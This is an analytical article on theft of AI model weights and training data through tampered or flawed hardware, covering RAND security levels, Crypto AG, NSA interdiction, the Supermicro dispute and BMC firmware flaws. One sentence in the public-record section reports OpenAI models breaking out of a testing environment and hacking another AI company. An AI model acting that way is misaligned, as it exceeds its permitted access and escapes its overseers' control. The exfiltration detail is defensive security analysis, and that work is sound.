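# Theft of AI model weights and training data through compromised hardware

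## What is stolen, and how hardware could give access to it

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) can run the model. The training data is the text, code, images and records from which the model learned its weights. A thief can steal either the weights or the data by, for example, tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting a software bug. Theft through compromised hardware instead uses the equipment, which includes the chips that do the arithmetic, the servers that hold them, the drives, the routers and cables, and the small controllers that manage all of these. Operators import much of this equipment through long chains of suppliers and can inspect very little of what happens inside it.

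Investigators have proved some cases of hardware tampering, others are only alleged, and many attacks are possible but not known to have happened. Judging how much any of them matters for AI requires knowing what a thief would want, where in a data centre it is exposed, and how fast it could be taken out.

### Weights and training data

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, covers only the weights because they are the end product of everything expensive about a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival needs computing power, data and know-how to reproduce such a model, but a thief can run a stolen copy with only the architecture, which they may be able to work out from the file, and enough computing power to produce answers. RAND put the price of that computing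 power at the time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief running a stolen copy also avoids the developer's monitoring and usage rules.

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish the size of their weight files, and the public figures are old. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, a profile of Anthropic's security chief from the days of Claude 2, put Claude's weights at about a terabyte, and RAND gave "terabytes" for GPT-4. Multiplying the number of weights by the bytes each one takes up gives a better estimate. Kimi K2, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released openly in July 2025, has about a trillion weights, so it fills two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and one terabyte at 8 bits. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST,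 describes a general move towards these shorter formats, which save memory and power. They also make a model quicker to steal. A thief who can run code next to the weights could shrink them further before sending them, with some loss of quality.

Training data is usually larger than model weights. GPT-4's was rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes, and datasets with video and images can be a thousand times larger. Much of this data is hardly worth stealing, since developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from dealers who also sell to others. The valuable part is the data nobody else has. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) cites data used outside chatbots, for transport safety and drug discovery, and Guo and Tomlinson add patient records and controlled government information.

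Part of a dataset is more useful to a thief than part of a model. Each item in a dataset can be read without the others, so one per cent of a hospital archive still contains the records of a great many patients. A model uses all its layers in turn to produce every answer, and with a tenth of them missing, the output is noise. A thief who is interrupted halfway through copying a model therefore usually has no working model.

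RAND lists the usefulness of partial weights as an open question. A thief with most of the layers and a lot of computing power might be able to retrain the rest. A company that has adapted an openly available model may store its changes in a small separate file, in which case a thief would need only that file. Even an incomplete set of weights can show how the developer built the model. That know-how is also a target in itself, and it is compact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valuable technique can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

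### Where the data is readable

Encryption protects weights and training data from anyone without the key, so their exposure at each point in a data centre depends on whether they are encrypted there.

Model weights and training data both start in storage. Raw training data typically sits in object storage, a system for huge collections that does little more than store and retrieve items. During training, the servers also write checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from which a run can resume after a failure. Encryption is standard here. RAND expects a best effort at it even at its lowest security level, and disk encryption with properly managed keys at the next. Encryption keeps a thief from reading a stolen drive, but it doesn't help if an attacker controls a server that holds the key, or finds a forgotten checkpoint that somebody copied to a less protected machine.

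The data moves from storage across the network. Operators normally encrypt what leaves the building, and they have more of it to encrypt now that some train one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which joins its data centres with dedicated fibre, and warn that attackers can target such links. Inside the building, accelerators (GPUs and other chips built for AI arithmetic) constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links, many of which let one machine write directly into another's memory. These links were designed for speed, and unless the operator adds encryption, data generally crosses them in readable form.

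At the server, the processor decrypts the data it needs and places it in host memory, the machine's main working memory, where the operating system and any component with direct memory access can read it. The data then moves to the accelerator's own memory, which is stacked in the same package as the chip. Weights are most exposed here because the chip needs the unencrypted numbers to do its calculations. When a language model answers a question, the accelerator reads the weights from this memory repeatedly, often once for every token it produces. A flaw called LeftoverLocals, which researchers disclosed in January 2024, let one program on a machine read data that another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including weights. Confidential computing, which processes data in a region that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine, reduces this exposure, but the data is still unencrypted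 inside that region.

If weights and training data are encrypted, a thief has to target the machines that compute with them or whatever holds the keys. A single compromised chip threatens training data more than weights. Operators split a large model over many accelerators, so one chip may hold only a slice of the weights, which is usually worthless. During training, the same chip also handles a share of the dataset, which is worth stealing even without the rest. To get a whole model, a thief would do better to compromise a storage server or a machine that loads the complete file before distributing it.

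### Four kinds of compromise

Accounts of hardware espionage tend to run together four things that call for different evidence and different remedies.

A maker can include the function in the design itself. An export version of TETRA, a radio standard used by police forces across the world, cut the encryption key to 32 bits, short enough for a computer to guess. RAND notes that this weakness dated from 1995 and became public only in 2023. A function included in the design reaches every customer, and comparing units can't reveal it because they all have it.

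An attacker can also alter the product during fabrication or assembly without the designer's knowledge. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuit a hardware Trojan. It has a payload that does the harm and a trigger that keeps the payload dormant until the right moment. Because the original design contains nothing malicious, an inspector with a good enough microscope could in principle find the Trojan by comparing the chip with its design files. This is difficult in practice because a modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors and few buyers ever see the files.

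Interdiction happens later, when an intelligence service intercepts a finished product on its way to a particular buyer, modifies it and sends it on. The operation is hard to notice from outside because it affects only that buyer's units, but comparing one of them with a clean unit from another shipment might expose it.

Finally, attackers can exploit flaws that were introduced by accident. In January 2024 researchers disclosed PixieFail, a set of flaws in the network code of widely used start-up firmware, the software that starts a server before its operating system loads. An attacker on the local network could use them to run code on the machine. Each vendor had to issue its own fix, and the flaws became public before all of them had done so. Management controllers, the small computers through which administrators control servers remotely, have a long record of similar flaws. An attacker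 can exploit such flaws without infiltrating a factory, but the owner can patch them once they are known, which is rarely possible with a malicious circuit.

A maker acting in bad faith can pass off a deliberate function as a mistake, because a planted bug looks like any other bug. Finding one proves that the equipment was open to attack, but doesn't show whether the maker intended it.

### A foothold, a view and a way out

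This kind of theft requires three things. The thief needs some control over a component inside the data centre. That component must have access to the data in readable form, or to a key that decrypts it. There must also be a channel through which the data can reach the thief.

Stealing weights through hardware requires a foothold, access to the weights in readable form, and a way to send them out. Public discussion focuses on the foothold, but most components that provide one lack at least one of the other two. A compromised power supply is inside the building but cannot read the weights directly. A network device may handle every byte of a model, but if the sender encrypted it, an attacker learns only how much data was sent. An accelerator offers the best access to the weights but has no internet connection of its own. The dangerous components are those that meet all three requirements,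 or that let an attacker move on to one that does.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, groups the routes for getting data out into the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, and covert channels, which hide data inside signals or traffic that look normal. Some covert channels need no network. RAND's examples include ultrasound from a computer's internal speaker and radio waves from a disk drive's cable. Isolated networks also tend to be less isolated than their owners believe. One expert told RAND that on classified networks, unplanned communication with the outside occurred about 300 times a year.

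Whether a channel is good enough comes down to one line of arithmetic:

time = size / rate

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The table applies the formula to four things a thief might want, assuming the channel runs continuously.

| Rate of the channel | 256-bit encryption key | 1 gigabyte of chosen records | 1 terabyte of weights | 10 terabytes of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | 0.3 seconds | 93 days | 254 years | about 2,500 years |
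| 1 megabit per second | under a millisecond | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 1 gigabit per second | under a microsecond | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | a few nanoseconds | 0.08 seconds | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |

The size of the weights is a defence, as IAPS argues, because nobody can memorise a terabyte or read it out over the telephone. But it defends only against very slow channels. A connection running at a quarter of a megabit per second, far less than a video call uses, moves a terabyte in about a year, and a hundred devices could each carry a hundredth of that traffic. The thief's main constraint is time, because the transfer must finish before somebody notices the leak, replaces the equipment or releases a better model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about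 every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, stealing a model is certainly worthwhile if it takes three months, but barely so if it takes five years.

The column for the key is important even though its numbers are tiny. RAND reports that many experts think a side channel (a chip's power draw, heat or radio emissions) is too slow to leak a full set of weights. But someone who has already copied the encrypted file, or who can tap the link that carries it, needs to leak only the 256-bit key.

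Defenders can also use an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. Guo and Tomlinson mention gateways that enforce such limits as an option for high-security sites. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about the idea. Some thought it would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first group for whole models. But a cap does little to protect keys, techniques or a gigabyte of patient files, which all fit under almost any limit that lets a business function. It also doesn't stop data leaving through a channel that bypasses the gateway.

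### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND used interviews with 32 experts to assess who could carry out such a theft, and its terms are now common in discussions of the subject. It defines five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), each a combination of people, time and money, and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each the protection needed against the attacker of the same number. It also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to reach the weights, and rates how likely a single operation at each capacity is to succeed with each vector.

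The last two columns below give those RAND scores for two routes relevant to hardware. One is compromising services and equipment that the developer uses, and the other is planting a backdoor in the algorithms, protocols or products that control access.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it | Success through services and equipment | Success through planted backdoors |
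|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | up to 20% | up to 20% |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | 20–40% | up to 20% |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | SL3 | 60–80% | up to 20% |
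| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4 | over 80% | 20–40% |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | over 80% | 20–40% |

RAND hedges its claims more at the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. The hardware requirements also become stricter, from careful sourcing at SL3 to audits of the code in every device at SL4. At SL5, RAND would accept hardware only from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source.

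Three of the 38 vectors are supply-chain attacks, which come through services and equipment, outside code that developers build into their own, and vendors who hold sensitive information. Hardware is also part of a separate, AI-specific vector that covers tampering with GPUs, software and data.

The table's "over 80%" score assumes an average technology company with SL1 protection, and it counts an operation as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. It is not the chance that a state can get a doctored chip into an AI laboratory. The "services and equipment" category also includes chat software, operating systems, office printers and contractors such as the heating and ventilation firm through which criminals reached the American retailer Target. Any state could find one weak supplier among so many. The much lower scores for planted backdoors are perhaps more accurate for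 hardware, though that row also covers cryptographic standards. RAND's experts disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks and about state attackers in general, so the scores are least certain for hardware.

The later study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, based largely on a workshop with 20 experts, separates software supply-chain attacks from hardware tampering, which the earlier study grouped together. They found that software supply-chain attacks are feasible for almost anyone, but that hardware tampering is substantially harder for OC1 and OC2 because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long local presence. They studied the theft of techniques rather than weights, but getting access to a factory is equally hard in both cases. Hardware tampering is therefore mainly an option for states, and perhaps for very well-funded criminals, while many more attackers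 could exploit an accidental flaw in hardware.

### Copying a model through its answers

Newspapers often describe distillation as theft, though it requires no access to the weights. A rival puts many questions to a model through its public interface, collects the answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. Guo and Tomlinson note that Anthropic has flagged campaigns of this kind. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let them move reasoning traces, the record of a model's intermediate steps, from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

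Distillation produces an imitation, which the copier must pay to train. Model extraction, a related attack, tries to work out the original weights from the model's answers. Researchers have used it to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the table that turns tokens into numbers. RAND asked experts about extracting a full model, and their answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The defence against both attacks is to monitor and limit queries to the model, and trustworthy chips would not help. Evidence that a company has distilled a rival's model is therefore not evidence about hardware, or vice versa.

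### The public record

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model appeared online in March 2023, after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked, and blamed an employee of an early customer. People with legitimate access leaked both models.

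OpenAI suffered what IAPS calls a significant breach in 2023. The company concluded that the intruder acted alone and had no tie to a foreign government, and it did not notify the authorities. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). None of these four cases is known to have involved theft through tampered or defective equipment.

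There are more warnings of such theft than incidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists hardware and firmware exploitation among the main threats to AI data centres. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers an assessment that neither data centres nor AI laboratories could keep weights from state-level attackers. Both are judgements about what an attacker could do. RAND's examples of attacks through equipment include Chinese tampering with computer hardware, which it qualifies with "allegedly".

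The lack of a known case proves less here than it would in most fields. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and states have especially strong reasons to keep hardware operations secret. Victims may not know they were attacked, or may not disclose it; when IAPS wrote, most AI companies had no duty to report a breach. Still, secrecy can explain away any lack of evidence, so that explanation deserves some suspicion. Attackers have repeatedly breached well-defended organisations through people and software, and an attacker who can get the weights from a careless customer has no reason to tamper with hardware at a factory. Tampering becomes attractive once those easier routes are closed. The evidence of how states carry it out comes from older operations against targets unrelated to AI.

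## Equipment altered before delivery: Crypto AG, intercepted routers and the disputed Supermicro report

Intelligence services tampered with equipment long before AI models were worth stealing. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold governments cipher machines the two agencies could break. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted network equipment on its way to buyers and put implants inside. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added spy chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro and its best-known customers flatly denied the report. The three cases differ greatly in the strength of their evidence and in their relevance to an AI data centre.

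### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune by selling the US Army the design of a portable cipher machine during the Second World War. After the war, most countries used Hagelin's machines, and American and British codebreakers could read the messages they encrypted. The machines scrambled a message by combining it with a long sequence generated by turning wheels, and codebreakers looked for regularities in that sequence. The wheels of the next model, the CX-52, moved irregularly, which defeated every existing method of attack.

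Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes what followed. In 1950 William Friedman, a senior American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin, proposed that Hagelin sell only machines whose messages the Americans could read, and let the CIA control sales of the secure ones, in return for $700,000. A US committee rejected the plan because it did not trust Hagelin, but he acted as if it had accepted. He passed on details of customers, sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 in 1952, and a year later suggested that the NSA design the machine's cipher. Nobody put the arrangement in writing. The CIA and the BND bought the company in equal shares in June 1970, and from June 1994 the CIA owned all of it.

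The weakness in Crypto AG's machines was in the cipher itself, so they needed no hidden transmitter or extra part. Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the summary of a Swiss parliamentary inquiry, which found that the company exported devices whose encryption an agency could break "with a realistic effort". Anyone who knew the weakness and could intercept the enciphered messages of a customer's army or embassy could read them. The Swiss intelligence service did this using intercepts from the Swiss army's radio receivers and technical details that the Americans agreed to let it have.

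Parts of an internal CIA history of the operation were published in February 2020, fifty years after the purchase, but the secret had been leaking for much of that time. Signals agencies from five European countries, including West Germany, formed an alliance in 1976 and swapped the weakened algorithms. Swiss intelligence learned who owned the company in 1993 but told almost nobody, and the Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but had to give up without an answer. Intel Today's *CRYPTO AG — “MINERVA A History* (2020) quotes a 1998 magazine article that already described the scheme and put the number of customer countries at 120. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who had long taken the backdoor for granted, remarked in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that the revelation wasn't really news. Yet Crypto AG stayed in business for two decades after the magazine article,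 until its liquidation in 2018.

The evidence for the Crypto AG operation is about as strong as evidence for a covert operation can be. The Swiss committee obtained a copy of the CIA history and confirmed that it was authentic, while noting small mistakes in its account of Switzerland. The Swiss intelligence service had also used the weaknesses in the company's machines to read foreign messages, which is stronger confirmation than any document.

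The operation needed the owners, a few executives and the cryptographers who supplied the weak designs, and it could work even if the customers were careful. Choosing targets was also easy, because a manufacturer knows who is buying and can ship a strong machine to one government and a weak one to another. The Swiss committee thought its own government had escaped weak Crypto AG devices because Swiss officials could inspect the machines and even influence their design, which they could do only with a domestic maker. But a second Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and to the bank UBS, as the Swiss broadcaster SRF later reported. Buying from a domestic firm makes inspection possible, but someone still has to inspect the devices.

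AI developers rely on devices that encrypt the links between data centres, drives that encrypt their own contents, and modules that store keys. A state that secretly owned a maker of such devices would need a product good enough to win the contract, very few engineers who knew about the weakness, and a separate way to collect the encrypted data, such as a tap on the fibre. Hiding a weak cipher is harder now than it was for Hagelin, because most products use published standards and a buyer can check one maker's output against another's. Weak keys are easier to hide, because a key drawn from a short secret list can look just like a random one. If the scheme worked, the state could copy the weights from the developer's own traffic at full speed, and an egress limit would detect nothing unusual.

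### The NSA's intercepted parcels

In June 2010 the head of the NSA's department for Access and Target Development described in the agency's internal newsletter how colleagues tampered with deliveries. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in May 2014. According to the article, the agency intercepts a shipment of servers or routers bound for a target and diverts it to a secret location. Staff of Tailored Access Operations, then the NSA's hacking unit, open the boxes and install a "beacon", an implant that will later contact the agency from inside the target's network. They then repackage the equipment and send it on. Greenwald's *how the NSA tampers with US-made internet routers* (2014) added that the packages left with a factory seal. The photographs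 published with the newsletter article appear to show staff working on a Cisco router, according to TechRadar's *Photos reveal NSA tampered with Cisco router prior to export*.

The article gives the example of Syria, whose state telecommunications company had ordered equipment for its internet backbone. The NSA altered the equipment on the way, and several months later a beacon in it contacted the agency. Operators used it to survey the network and discovered that the country's mobile phone traffic ran over the same backbone. They soon began automatically extracting call records, which included the subscribers, the people they spoke to and their locations. They also had a way to access the calls themselves.

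The Intercept's *NSA Supply Chain Attack From PMR 4-24-13* (2019) reproduces an April 2013 slide that shows more clearly how much work was involved. The target was a closed network for classified internet telephone calls. Analysts found the network's plans, identified the equipment order and tracked the order to a supplier in China. They arranged for the hacking unit to get into key support staff's computers. They drafted urgent cables to overseas stations and foreign partners, and changed their working hours to collaborate with those stations in near-real time. They also supplied the documents that the team on the ground needed to copy the original packing.

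Neither the manufacturer nor the buyer has to cooperate in an operation like this. The NSA needed partners who could reach parcels abroad, and The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) found that staff of the NSA's clandestine collection programme worked inside operations run by the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency picks targets one at a time, by name, so each operation takes a lot of work and exposes very few devices to discovery.

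The evidence for the NSA's interceptions comes from its own working papers. A newsletter writer has some reason to boast, but the Syrian account is specific and unflattering in places (the agency had not known what it was getting into). The NSA's *Classification Guide for Computer Network Exploitation* (2015) also lists supply-chain and hardware-implant operations among its standing categories, which would be unlikely if the agency had done this only once. The NSA was not alone. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, a survey of the Snowden documents on supply chains, includes an American intelligence report that France delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. That report relies on a source with only indirect access, so it is weaker evidence than the NSA's account of its own work. The same documents describe front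 companies that Germany's BND had set up by 2005 to gain access to computer components.

To do the same to an AI developer, a foreign service would first have to know which machines were worth altering. Servers arrive by the thousand, the buyer may be a cloud company rather than the developer, and most of the machines handle only part of a model. A storage server or a switch on the administrators' network would be a better target. The service would then need to stop the shipment somewhere it could reach and hold it long enough to open it, without revealing the interception through a late delivery.

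The implant would also need a way to send data to its operators, and the Syrian case makes this look easier than it is likely to be in an AI cluster. Backbone equipment is already connected to the internet, and call records are small. An implant in an AI cluster may be several networks away from the nearest outside connection, with a terabyte to send. An intact seal on the packaging offers little assurance against attackers who can copy seals, so the buyer has to compare the device's firmware (the built-in software that runs it) and circuit board with those of a clean unit. Few buyers have the time or the reference unit to do that for every device.

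### The report on Supermicro

Bloomberg's story, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, appeared on 4 October 2018. It alleged that officers of China's People's Liberation Army had bribed, threatened or cajoled at least four subcontracted factories into adding a chip smaller than a grain of rice to Supermicro's server motherboards. According to the story, the boards reached almost 30 companies, including Apple, a major bank and government contractors. It also alleged that Amazon found the chips while considering buying Elemental Technologies, and told the FBI. The reporters relied on 17 unnamed sources, six of them current or former senior national security officials.

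The alleged target on each board was the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). On the day the report was published, Weaver (2018) explained in *The China SuperMicro Hack* how a tiny chip could compromise the BMC. A BMC loads part of its start-up code from a memory chip over as few as two wires. A rogue chip on those wires can supply altered code instead, and memory chips less than a millimetre across were already on sale. Once its code has been replaced, the BMC can take over the whole server. The backdoor would then contact a computer under Chinese control and wait for instructions.

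Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, found the attack described in the Supermicro report plausible and expected independent confirmation within weeks. He reasoned that companies would test their servers, and that a security firm seeking publicity would need only one altered board to settle the matter. No confirmation came, and by early 2019 Weaver had concluded that the story was false, but he still maintained that the attack would have worked.

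The denials were unusually strong. Apple said there was "no truth" to the claim that it had found malicious chips. Amazon said there were so many inaccuracies that they were hard to count. Supermicro said that no customer had ever told it of such a chip and that an outside company's audit had found none. Spokespeople for the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they saw no reason to doubt the companies, though this does not mean the agencies had examined the boards. Firms sometimes lie about breaches, but Pixel Envy (2021), a technology blog, pointed out that denials this categorical would have carried severe penalties if evidence had shown they were false.

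Two of the story's few named sources also doubted its conclusions. One of them, the hardware security trainer Joe FitzPatrick, doubted its account of how spies had used the BMC. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought that if so many chips had been planted, someone would already have produced a photograph of one, and that easier and less obvious backdoors were available. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, citing more than 100 interviews.

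In February 2021 the same two reporters published a long follow-up that widened their claim to more than a decade of Chinese exploitation of Supermicro products, citing 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. As quoted by Schneier (2021) in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, five of them described an FBI counterintelligence investigation that began around 2012, in which agents used secret-court warrants to monitor the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers. Another source, who was named, recalled a briefing by US Air Force officials about added chips on the company's boards. Supermicro again denied the claims.

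The sequel gives better evidence that there was an investigation than that there was a chip. A warrant against a few employees means that a court saw grounds to watch them, and a briefing is only secondhand evidence. Wccftech's *Bloomberg wants you to believe in its mythical Supermicro spy chips* quotes one analyst's guess that a source had misunderstood an FBI briefing meant to warn companies about Chinese supply-chain activity in general. This would explain how several honest officials could confirm the story even if no chip existed. Daring Fireball's *Bloomberg, at Long Last, Follows up on ‘The Big Hack’* (2021) dismissed the sequel as sophistry. Hackett's *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (2021) was milder but no more convinced.

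More than eight years after the first story, nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. The simplest explanation is that none exist. Defenders of the story can reply that the FBI might be holding the boards as evidence, or that the government kept quiet to protect its sources. Weaver had raised the second possibility, since warning the victims would have told China that the Americans knew. Secrecy could keep one or two boards out of sight, but that is much harder to believe for thousands of servers at almost 30 companies, whose engineers all had a reason to look from October 2018 onwards.

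The alleged operation also differs from interdiction in scale. Somebody would have had to change the board's design at several factories and keep the staff there quiet. The attackers would have had little control over who received the altered boards, and would have relied on the phone-home call to learn which ones had reached useful targets. A factory attack on AI developers could be better targeted, because relatively few companies buy servers built for large AI clusters. A corrupted BMC in a machine that loads a whole model might well reach the weights, but it would still need an outbound connection from the administrators' network, where an unexplained call to a foreign address is relatively easy to spot. If one customer found the alteration, every other customer would check the same spot on the same board.

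### What would prove an implant

To show convincingly that a chip was added, independent laboratories would need to examine the board. They would have to find a part that does not appear in the design files or on a clean unit of the same model, then show that it does something hostile, such as changing the code a BMC loads. This would establish that the board has an implant, but not who put it there. Someone could add a chip to a used server, so investigators would also need to know who has had the board since it left the factory and whether boards from the same batch carry the same part. Linking the implant to a government would take further evidence, such as the control server it contacts or documents from its makers.

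Proving that a server is clean is far more difficult. FitzPatrick told The Intercept that it would take destructive testing against a trustworthy reference, and that defining such a reference is "difficult to impossible". Supermicro's audit could not have ruled out an altered board somewhere, and it would be unfair to ask that of any company.

Bloomberg should be expected to produce a photograph of the chip it reported, but a photograph is the wrong test for the other cases. Crypto AG's machines had no foreign part to photograph, and the internal history and the agencies' ability to read the messages settled the matter. The NSA's implants included altered firmware, which leaves the board looking normal. Trammell Hudson, a researcher who has found flaws of this kind in Apple laptops, told The Intercept that he knew of only one public disclosure of compromised firmware in actual use, the hard-drive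 implants that the security company Kaspersky Lab announced in 2015. Hudson thought that either the industry is bad at finding such implants or attackers keep them for very select targets. Both are probably true, given what the Snowden documents contain.

### From past operations to AI data centres

Past cases show that states have altered equipment before delivery, but not that they are doing so to AI data centres. The United States certainly had the ability and used it, as did West Germany through Crypto AG. The public evidence is thinner for China, the state that American AI companies worry about most. A secret American intelligence estimate of 2009, among the Snowden documents, credited China with remote and insider access and "probably supply chain operations". The estimate also acknowledged that American intelligence agencies lacked the access and technology to detect such operations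 reliably. A page from 2012 on the agencies' internal wiki listed two makers' start-up firmware as "currently compromised", apparently in connection with China, but The Intercept cautions that the word may only have meant that the firmware had known flaws. These gaps in the evidence do not make Chinese tampering unlikely, but people who call it an established fact are often relying on the Supermicro story, which is too weak to establish it.

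Attackers who can tamper with hardware may also choose not to. The NSA used supply-chain operations to reach what one of its presentations called "isolated or complex networks", but such operations seem to have been rare compared with ordinary hacking. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said an attack at the design or manufacturing stage is highly risky for the attacker, who has many safer alternatives. Hardware tampering is therefore mainly a concern for the AI developers who isolate their weights most carefully.

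What should one make of the fact that nobody has found an implant in an AI data centre? That depends on how likely an operation would have been to come to light. If *p* is the probability one gives to an operation before considering the silence, and *d* is the chance that it would have become public by now, then

probability after silence = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Someone might start with a probability of 20 per cent, a figure invented for illustration. For chips planted in thousands of boards at dozens of companies, *d* might be 90 per cent, and the lack of public evidence lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. For a few intercepted servers with altered firmware, *d* might be 10 per cent, and the probability falls only to about 18 per cent. Most other starting figures would show a similar contrast. The lack of public evidence therefore counts heavily against a mass implant of the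 kind Bloomberg described, but hardly at all against the kind of operation the NSA ran.

Banning foreign equipment would not solve the problem either. The 2009 estimate judged that keeping foreign hardware and software out of sensitive American networks was already extremely difficult, and that an adversary could get around a ban with front companies and insiders in the United States. Weaver has proposed a less demanding rule, under which government computers would be designed so that only the central processor has to be trustworthy. American companies would make that processor in the United States, and China could supply the rest. Weaver expected such purchasing rules to take a couple of years to work. The proposal suits AI servers less well than office computers, because the accelerators hold the weights and would also have to be trustworthy. When American intelligence analysts listed places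 to hide an implant, in the years before large AI models, they worried about the graphics processor because it could read the screen.

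## Flaws in server management chips and drive firmware

The NSA had to find, open and reseal a parcel to put an implant in the router inside. An attacker who knows of a flaw in a server's firmware can instead install hostile code over a network, long after the server has passed inspection. The server's management controller (BMC) and the small controller inside every drive are well suited to this because they run their own software, out of the operating system's reach. Researchers have found many flaws in BMCs, and the US government lists one of them as exploited in real attacks. The best-documented case involving drives dates from 2015.

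### What a BMC can do

A BMC is a small computer on the server's motherboard, with its own processor, memory and operating system, and usually its own network port. It runs independently of the main processor and works even when the server is shut down, as TechRadar's *Experts warn Supermicro motherboards can be infected with "unremovable" new malware* explains. Administrators depend on it to manage large numbers of servers remotely. They can use it to turn a server on and off, read its temperatures, choose what it boots from and install new firmware, including the BMC's own.

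An intruder with administrator access to the BMC gets the same powers. They can restart the server from their own disk image, as someone with physical access could do with a USB stick. They can also tamper with the server's start-up firmware (UEFI). Code planted there can change the operating system as it loads, before any security program has started.

Reinstalling the operating system does not remove malicious code from the BMC or UEFI firmware, which is stored in memory chips on the motherboard. The code remains even if the owner wipes or replaces every drive. In 2019 Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, put altered BMC firmware on a bare-metal cloud server (a whole physical machine rented to one customer). The firmware was still there after the server passed to the next customer, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. AI developers rent a great deal of hardware, and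 a new tenant cannot easily tell whether the previous one altered the firmware.

### The MegaRAC flaw

Many server makers license their BMC firmware rather than write it. MegaRAC, from the American company AMI, is a popular choice, so a single mistake in it can expose servers from competing brands at once. Eclypsium names AMD, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the companies whose servers use it. Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers* adds HPE, Asus and ASRock, and counts over a dozen vendors in total.

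In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a MegaRAC flaw affecting Redfish, the web interface that administrators and their tools use to send commands to a BMC. MegaRAC trusted requests from the BMC's own server, but it identified a request's source from text supplied by the sender. An outsider could forge that text and gain full administrative control without a password. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* noted that the flaw closely resembled a MegaRAC flaw from 2023, so AMI had already been warned about this part of its code.

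On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing "evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2025). Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the fix or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium says it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

CISA's notice does not identify an attacker, victim or purpose, and little else is public about the real attacks. The listing is good evidence that someone has used the flaw in an attack, but not that the target was an AI company. Eclypsium argues that states and criminals probably already know that BMCs offer a way to steal training data. That is a reasonable guess, but Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks. Most of the consequences it lists are sabotage, such as ransomware, endless restarts and voltage commands that destroy the hardware, whereas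 a thief would want the server to run normally for months.

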